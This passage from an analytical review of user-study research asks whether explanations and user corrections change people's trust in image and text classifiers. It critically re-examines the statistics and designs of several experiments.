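After each set of ten images, participants rated their trust that the AI had learned the correct rule. The ratings rose significantly over the session in the group shown no explanations and in the group shown the right reasons. They did not rise significantly in the group shown the wrong reasons, even though the AI's last ten answers were all correct. That group also scored lower than both others on a general trust questionnaire at the end. The group shown the right reasons did not score significantly higher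 on that questionnaire than the group shown no explanations.

Schramowski and colleagues conclude that people do not forgive wrong explanations even when the predictions are correct. But their data show only that trust did not rise, not that people lost trust they already had. Participants could not correct anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chance to fix the rule would have raised their trust.

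Their doubts were reasonable. If the top row of an image is white, black, white, the image is positive, but an AI that looked only at the middle and right pixels of that row would call it negative. If the top row is black, white, white, the AI would call a negative image positive. On images with random pixels, the AI's rule and the correct rule disagree whenever the top right pixel is white and the other two pixels in that row differ, which happens a quarter of the time. The AI would therefore be right on only about 75% of such images, despite its perfect score on the last ten.

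### When lower trust is a good thing

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a classifier is in the setting where people will use it. A drop in trust can improve calibration or make it worse, so a study with a single classifier can't show whether explanations help. Explanations that improve calibration should widen the gap in trust between good and bad classifiers, while explanations that only make people more suspicious should lower trust in both.

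Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison, using the shares of people who would trust each classifier, with the feedback groups combined.

| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69% | 74% |
| Explanation | 38% | 78% |

People with explanations distinguished the classifiers much more clearly. The comparison is informal because participants were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, but the recruitment and the emails were the same. Similarly, in Ghai and colleagues' study of income predictions, only people who saw explanations trusted the mature model clearly more than the beginner model.

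However, the combined figures hide a difference among people who saw no explanations. Those who gave no feedback also told the classifiers apart, with 57% trusting the weak one and 90% the strong one. Those who gave feedback did not, with 75% trusting the weak one and 67% the strong one. They may have been rating the improved classifier that the researchers had promised them. Their feedback would have raised the weak classifier's accuracy by seven to ten points, so some extra trust was justified if they expected an update. The same trust would be misplaced in a product that collects feedback and never uses it.

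Whether the weak classifier deserved to be trusted also depends on what a mistake costs. Using it saves time as long as

error rate × time lost per misfiled email < time to sort one email by hand

If sorting an email by hand takes 5 seconds and tracking down a misfiled one takes 60, the classifier saves time only if it is wrong on fewer than 8.3% of emails. The strong classifier is wrong on 5.6% and the weak one on 23.5%, so an explanation that discourages people from using the weak one saves them time. If tracking down an email takes only 15 seconds, the limit rises to 33%. Both classifiers then save time, and a person who rejects the weak one because of its odd words is worse off.

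People's reasons for distrust also matter. Schramowski and colleagues' participants knew the correct rule and could see that the AI's differed from it. Someone reading a review classifier's explanation has no such rule to compare it with. She may wrongly lose trust over "fit", which is a reliable sign of a complaint about car parts, and wrongly keep her trust when she sees "premium", which is a shortcut.

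## Whether giving corrections makes people think less of the classifier

Smith-Renner and colleagues found that people trusted a weak text classifier more when they could correct it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found the opposite with a program that looks for faces in photographs. People who corrected the program trusted it less and thought it less accurate. A July 2026 extension of that study to text found no sign that correcting words lowers people's opinion of a classifier, but its experiments were too small to rule it out.

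### Ninety photographs

Crowdworkers looked at three rounds of 30 photographs, with 20 in each round showing people and ten showing other things, such as animals or empty scenery. The researchers had drawn boxes around faces by hand and made them look like the output of a face-detection program. They also added mistakes, about half of which were missed faces and half boxes around things that were not faces.

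One group only marked the program's result for each photograph as right or wrong, and believed their answers went to the researchers for quality control. The other group also fixed the mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the program would learn from their corrections between rounds. Within each group, the program's accuracy rose over the three rounds for some people, fell for others, and stayed the same for the rest. The analysis covers 153 people, about 25 for each of the six combinations of group and accuracy pattern.

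After every round, participants estimated the program's accuracy as a percentage. The people who corrected boxes gave lower estimates and reported less trust, whether or not the program had improved. Honeycutt and colleagues concluded that designers should consider how asking for feedback affects users' trust.

But the people who corrected boxes, unlike the other group, also believed that the program was learning from them. Someone who draws a box around a missed face may be disappointed if the program misses another face in the next round, because her work seems to have had no effect. That disappointment would come from expecting the program to learn, not from drawing the box. The other group also judged every photograph, so the study compared a lot of feedback with a little, not with none.

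### Separating the boxes from the promise

The 2026 extension, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, begins by separating these two differences. Its first experiment used the same photographs and kept the program's accuracy at 80% throughout (18 mistakes in 90 photographs). The researchers say they stopped varying the accuracy because it had produced no significant findings, although the 2020 paper reports some. They kept the 2020 data for two of the four groups and recruited new crowdworkers for the other two.

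| | Told that answers go to the researchers | Told that the program will update |
|---|---|---|
| Marked photographs right or wrong | 2020 data | New data |
| Also corrected the boxes | New data | 2020 data |

The analysis covers 107 people. The table below gives the F statistic for each effect where the paper reports one. F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and is around 1 when the groups differ only by chance.

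| Measure | Effect of correcting boxes | Effect of expecting updates |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | F = 3.71, not significant | F = 0.17, not significant |
| Perceived change in the program | F = 3.95, significant | Not significant |
| Trust | Not significant | Not significant |

According to the paper's abstract, the 2020 study found that giving feedback on a task with a right answer lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the program improved. In the new experiment, the program never improved, and neither trust nor perceived accuracy differed significantly between the groups. The only significant result was that people who corrected boxes thought the program had changed more for the worse.

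Even that result is barely significant. With 107 people, an F of 3.95 corresponds to a p-value of about .0495, and the usual limit is .05. The F of 3.71 for perceived accuracy corresponds to about .057 (the paper prints .050). The evidence for the two effects is therefore about equally strong, although only the first counts as significant. Because the researchers tested the effect of correcting boxes on three measures, a common adjustment would lower the limit to .017 (.05/3), which neither result meets.

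The experiment is also not an independent check on the earlier one. If the 2020 participants were spread evenly, about 51 of the 107 people came from the study that produced the original claim. The researchers do not report results for the new participants alone.

Reusing the data also makes it impossible to tell whether the two differences reinforce each other. Correcting boxes might annoy people only when they expect the program to learn, for example. The test for this is the interaction:

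interaction = (corrected, update) − (marked only, update) − (corrected, no update) + (marked only, no update)

The two groups with a plus sign are the 2020 groups, and the two with a minus sign are the new ones. If the new crowdworkers rated more generously, that would look like an interaction or could hide a real one. The separate effects of correcting and of expecting updates do not have this problem, because each compares one old and one new group with the other old and new groups.

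Not everyone who was promised an update was convinced either. On average, these people rated "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of 7 (SD 1.56). If the answers were roughly bell-shaped, about a fifth of them disagreed. Such doubts may partly explain why expecting updates had no effect.

### History or computer science

For the second experiment, the researchers trained a naive Bayes classifier to predict whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. They analysed the answers of 144 crowdworkers, who each read 45 passages in three rounds of 15. The classifier was right on 80% of the passages in every round, so each person saw nine mistakes. The screen showed each prediction with the five words that had contributed most to it.

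Everyone rated how relevant those words were. The three groups differed in what else they did and in what they believed:

- The no-feedback group believed that their answers went to human researchers and would not change the classifier.
- The decision-based group corrected wrong predictions and believed that the classifier would learn from their answers.
- The explanation-based group did the same and also made their own list of the most relevant words, which they could put in order of importance.

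As with the photographs, the researchers did not update the classifier. They repeated the experiment with 94 computing students and varied the order of the three sets of passages between participants. These students were not lay users, and about half of the subject matter came from their own field.

| Difference between the three feedback groups | Crowdworkers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | p = .389 | p = .422 |
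| Relevance of the highlighted words | p = .619 | p = .430 |
| Trust | p = .431 | p = .226 |

None of these differences is close to significant. (The students' trust test has the degrees of freedom for 104 people, so it seems to include ten whom the researchers had excluded for misjudging too many predictions.)

### Three poisoned words

The researchers gave the classifier some flaws for people to correct. They trained it on only the first 70% of each textbook, so it had no data on words that appear only in the later chapters. They also poisoned three words, "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", by swapping each word's values between the two subjects.

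Suppose "hardware" occurs 40 times per 10,000 words in the computer science books and once per 10,000 in the history books. Its log ratio is log(40/1), or 3.69 points towards computer science. After the swap, it counts 3.69 points towards history, so each occurrence puts the score 7.4 points further towards history than it should be. When the classifier put a passage about computers under history for this reason, "hardware" would probably be among the five highlighted words, and anyone could see that it was counted towards the wrong subject.

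The researchers analysed only perceived accuracy, relevance ratings and trust. They do not report how often participants removed the poisoned words, or whether participants removed those words more often than sound ones, although the experiment could have shown how many planted faults lay users find.

A count of removals would have been hard to interpret in any case, because it would have scored a correct response as a miss. Someone who corrected the prediction to computer science then had to list the words most relevant to the passage, and "hardware" belongs on that list. The right response was to change the label and keep the word, which together mark "hardware" as a sign of computer science.

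### An improvement that never happened

Participants' estimates of the classifier's accuracy rose during the text experiments, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Crowdworkers' estimates rose significantly from each round to the next. Students' estimates were significantly higher after the third round than after the first, and so were their ratings of the highlighted words. With the photographs, people's estimates fell.

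Part of the rise in the crowdworkers' estimates may have come from the order of the passages, which was the same for every crowdworker. The last 15 passages may have contained more forgivable mistakes or more sensible highlighted words. The round accounted for about 17% of the variation in estimates among the crowdworkers but only 4.5% among the students, who saw the passages in different orders. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the order may not explain all of the gap, and the students' estimates still rose.

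The researchers suggest that people gradually came to accept the classifier's way of reasoning. That is possible, but giving feedback doesn't seem to have caused it. The estimates also rose in the no-feedback group, whose members had no reason to think the classifier was learning, and the rise did not differ significantly between the groups.

It is also unclear whether people believed that the classifier had improved. After each round, they estimated how likely it was to classify a passage correctly. Someone who says 65% after the first round and 78% after the third may think the classifier has improved, or may have realized that her first guess was too low. With the photographs, the researchers asked people directly whether the program had changed, but they report no such question for the text experiments.

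The opposite trends for photographs and text could have a simple cause. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory task with the help of an automated aid, and its failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Suppose people's opinion of a program rises a little after each right answer and falls by more after each wrong one. For a program that is right 80% of the time,

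average change per answer = 0.8 × rise after a right answer − 0.2 × fall after a wrong answer

People's opinion of the program stays the same over time if a wrong answer lowers it exactly four times as much as a right answer raises it. If a wrong answer has a larger effect than that, their opinion falls, and if it has a smaller effect, their opinion rises. The effect may well be larger when a program misses a face in plain view and smaller when it misfiles a paragraph. The trends for the two tasks would then differ even if nobody gave feedback.

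If workers at the car accessories shop say the review classifier has improved since they corrected it, their opinion is little evidence that it has. To find out, the shop needs to test the classifier on new reviews.

### Why would correcting a mistake lower someone's opinion?

The researchers think that people who correct mistakes pay more attention to them, and that this does harm only when the corrections are objective. Their argument has five steps:

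1. Correcting a mistake takes longer than noticing it.
2. The extra time makes the mistake easier to remember.
3. People judge a program's accuracy by the mistakes they remember.
4. If there is only one right answer, correcting feels like cleaning up after a faulty program.
5. If the answer is partly a matter of opinion, such as which words matter most, correcting feels like teaching the program to think as the user does, and this offsets the harm.

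The first step is plausible, but time spent on mistakes could explain the results without any difference between facts and opinions. In the photograph task, people had extra work only when the program was wrong. If judging a photograph takes 4 seconds and fixing its boxes takes 8 more, someone who only judges photographs spends 20% of her time on the 18 wrong ones, while someone who also fixes boxes spends 43%. In the text task, people could edit the word list whether the prediction was right or wrong. If judging a passage takes 20 seconds and editing its words takes 10, the explanation-based group would still have spent 20% of their time on mistakes. Asking people to edit the words only when the prediction is wrong would test whether this matters.

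Nobody tested whether people who corrected boxes remembered more mistakes. A direct test would be to ask participants afterwards which photographs the program had got wrong. The memory-task study supports the idea that mistakes strongly affect people's judgement. But the two groups with photographs saw the same mistakes, so we also need evidence that correcting a mistake affects judgement more than spotting it does.

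The 2026 paper also cites *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that treating users as a source of corrections lowers their trust. All the participants in that study gave feedback, so it does not compare people who give feedback with people who don't. They helped to train a simulated image classifier by checking its labels for 25 images. Some saw images on which the classifier was confident, some saw ones on which it was unsure, and others saw a mixture or a sequence from one kind to the other. People who saw only confident predictions trusted the classifier more afterwards and changed fewer of its labels.

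The study is still relevant to correcting classifiers because it shows that the choice of examples affects users' opinion of the classifier. Suppose a classifier that uses active learning is right on 90% of all emails but on only 60% of the uncertain ones it selects for the user to label. A user who judges it by those emails will think it much worse than it is, however she feels about correcting it. Iuzzolino and colleagues suggest considering the user's trust as well as the classifier's learning when choosing which examples to show.

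### Facts, opinions and control

The distinction between facts and opinions is the weakest part of the argument. The decision-based group in the text experiments corrected the predicted subject, which is a matter of fact when, for example, a passage comes from a history book. If correcting objective mistakes lowers people's opinion of a classifier, this group should have thought less of it than the no-feedback group did, but there was no significant difference. The comparison may be weak, because the no-feedback group also had to decide whether each prediction was right. Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants corrected equally objective labels, hockey or baseball, and doing so raised their trust in the weak classifier.

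The researchers acknowledge that word relevance is not purely a matter of opinion either. Two people may reasonably disagree about whether "empire" or "treaty" matters more in a history passage, but nobody would defend "hardware" as a sign of history. Removing it from the list is much like deleting a box around a dog in an image.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides a harder test. Its participants forecast how high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, and each student had an actual rank. The 2026 paper nevertheless counts it among the studies in which people liked having a say because the answers were subjective.

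In the first of three studies, 288 people made 20 such forecasts and could earn a bonus of up to five dollars for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model was available and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In three of the four groups, people had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. If they chose the model, one group had to accept its forecasts unchanged, another could adjust each one by up to ten percentiles, and a third could overrule ten of the 20. People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts. In a later study, people who could make changes were also more satisfied and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did.

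People can therefore think better of a program when they can correct it, even if there is a right answer. The forecasting task also differed from the photograph task in two other ways. The forecasters did not know the right answer when they made their adjustments, so they were not fixing obvious mistakes. Their adjustments also took effect at once, since the adjusted forecast determined the bonus. The people who drew boxes changed only the picture, and had to trust the researchers that the program would learn. Correcting a text classifier falls between these two tasks, because people can usually see when a label is wrong but often can't tell whether a word in the explanation is, and what they gain from correcting it depends on how the program uses their answer.

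Dietvorst and colleagues found that how much people could change the forecasts made little difference. They conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not as much as possible. If the same is true of classifiers, letting corrections have a small but visible effect may increase trust more than offering many controls. However, their participants could change only individual forecasts, not the model that produced them.

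### Photographs and texts differ in too many ways

The 2026 paper compares results from different experiments, so whatever else differed between them could explain why photographs and texts gave different results.

| | Photographs | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Items and mistakes | 90 items, 18 mistakes | 45 items, 9 mistakes |
| Average session | 11 minutes | 19 minutes (crowdworkers), 24 minutes (students) |
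| Reasons for the prediction | None | Five words |
| What people corrected | The program's answer | Its answer, its reasons or both |
| Comparison group | Marked items right or wrong | Gave no feedback that they expected to count |

The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly, and that the highlighted words explained the predictions in a way that boxes around faces do not. A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same texts and classifier. One group could correct something factual, such as which words are place names, while the other chose the words they found most relevant. Both would do the same amount of work, so any difference in trust would be easier to attribute to subjectivity.

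The effects of feedback may not differ much between photographs and text. In the 2026 experiments, feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy with either. The only significant effect with photographs was on perceived change, and the paper reports no results on that measure with text. The claim of a difference therefore relies mainly on the 2020 study, which also changed what people expected of the program.

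The text results also do not show that feedback has no effect. With photographs, the effect of correcting boxes on people's view of how the program had changed was about 0.38 standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size. In the text studies, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups extends about 0.40 standard deviations on either side of the estimate with about 48 crowdworkers per group, and about 0.50 with about 31 students per group. Even if the estimates had been exactly zero, both intervals would have included an effect of 0.38.

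The same assumptions give the chance of missing an effect of that size. A comparison of two groups would detect it about 47% of the time with the crowdworkers and 33% of the time with the students. Both experiments would miss it with probability

(1 − 0.47) × (1 − 0.33) = 0.36

Even if correcting words lowered people's opinion as much as correcting boxes did, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that neither experiment detected the effect. The results make a large harmful effect unlikely, but not a moderate one.

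### Should developers give the feedback instead?

In their 2021 survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni say it is safer to take feedback from developers or from subject experts on the team than from end users, because faulty classifiers tend to produce implausible explanations, which lower users' trust, and because it was unclear whether giving feedback raises or lowers that trust. The evidence on feedback then came largely from Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments and the 2020 photograph study, which pointed in opposite directions.

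For text classifiers, the newer results weaken the second reason. The study that pointed to harm used photographs, and its extension found no clear harm with text. The first reason still applies, but it concerns showing explanations, not asking for corrections. A company worried about implausible explanations could let users correct labels without showing them explanations.

The advice also depends on who will use the classifier afterwards. If the car accessories shop pays crowdworkers to correct its review classifier, their trust in it matters little to the shop because they won't be using it. A hospital might instead ask a doctor on the development team to correct a classifier of medical records. She is a subject expert, as the survey recommends, but she may have to rely on the classifier later, and if correcting its mistakes lowers people's trust, it may lower hers. The students in the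 third experiment knew far more about computing than most users, but their results showed the same effects of feedback as the crowdworkers' did.

Protecting users' trust may also deprive the classifier of information that only users have. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni accept that some faults need feedback from end users, and suggest collecting it implicitly in those cases, by observing how people use the system after seeing its explanations. For instance, when a user moves a message to the baseball folder, an email program could treat the move as a corrected label. If dwelling on mistakes is what lowers trust, this should help, because the user spends no extra time on them.

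But a moved message doesn't show which word misled the classifier, and the user might have moved it for another reason, such as to read it later with her other baseball news. If she doesn't know that the program learns from what she does, she also loses the sense of control that seems to have made Dietvorst and colleagues' participants willing to use an imperfect model. One compromise would be for the program to learn from moved messages by default and offer the word controls to users who ask for them.
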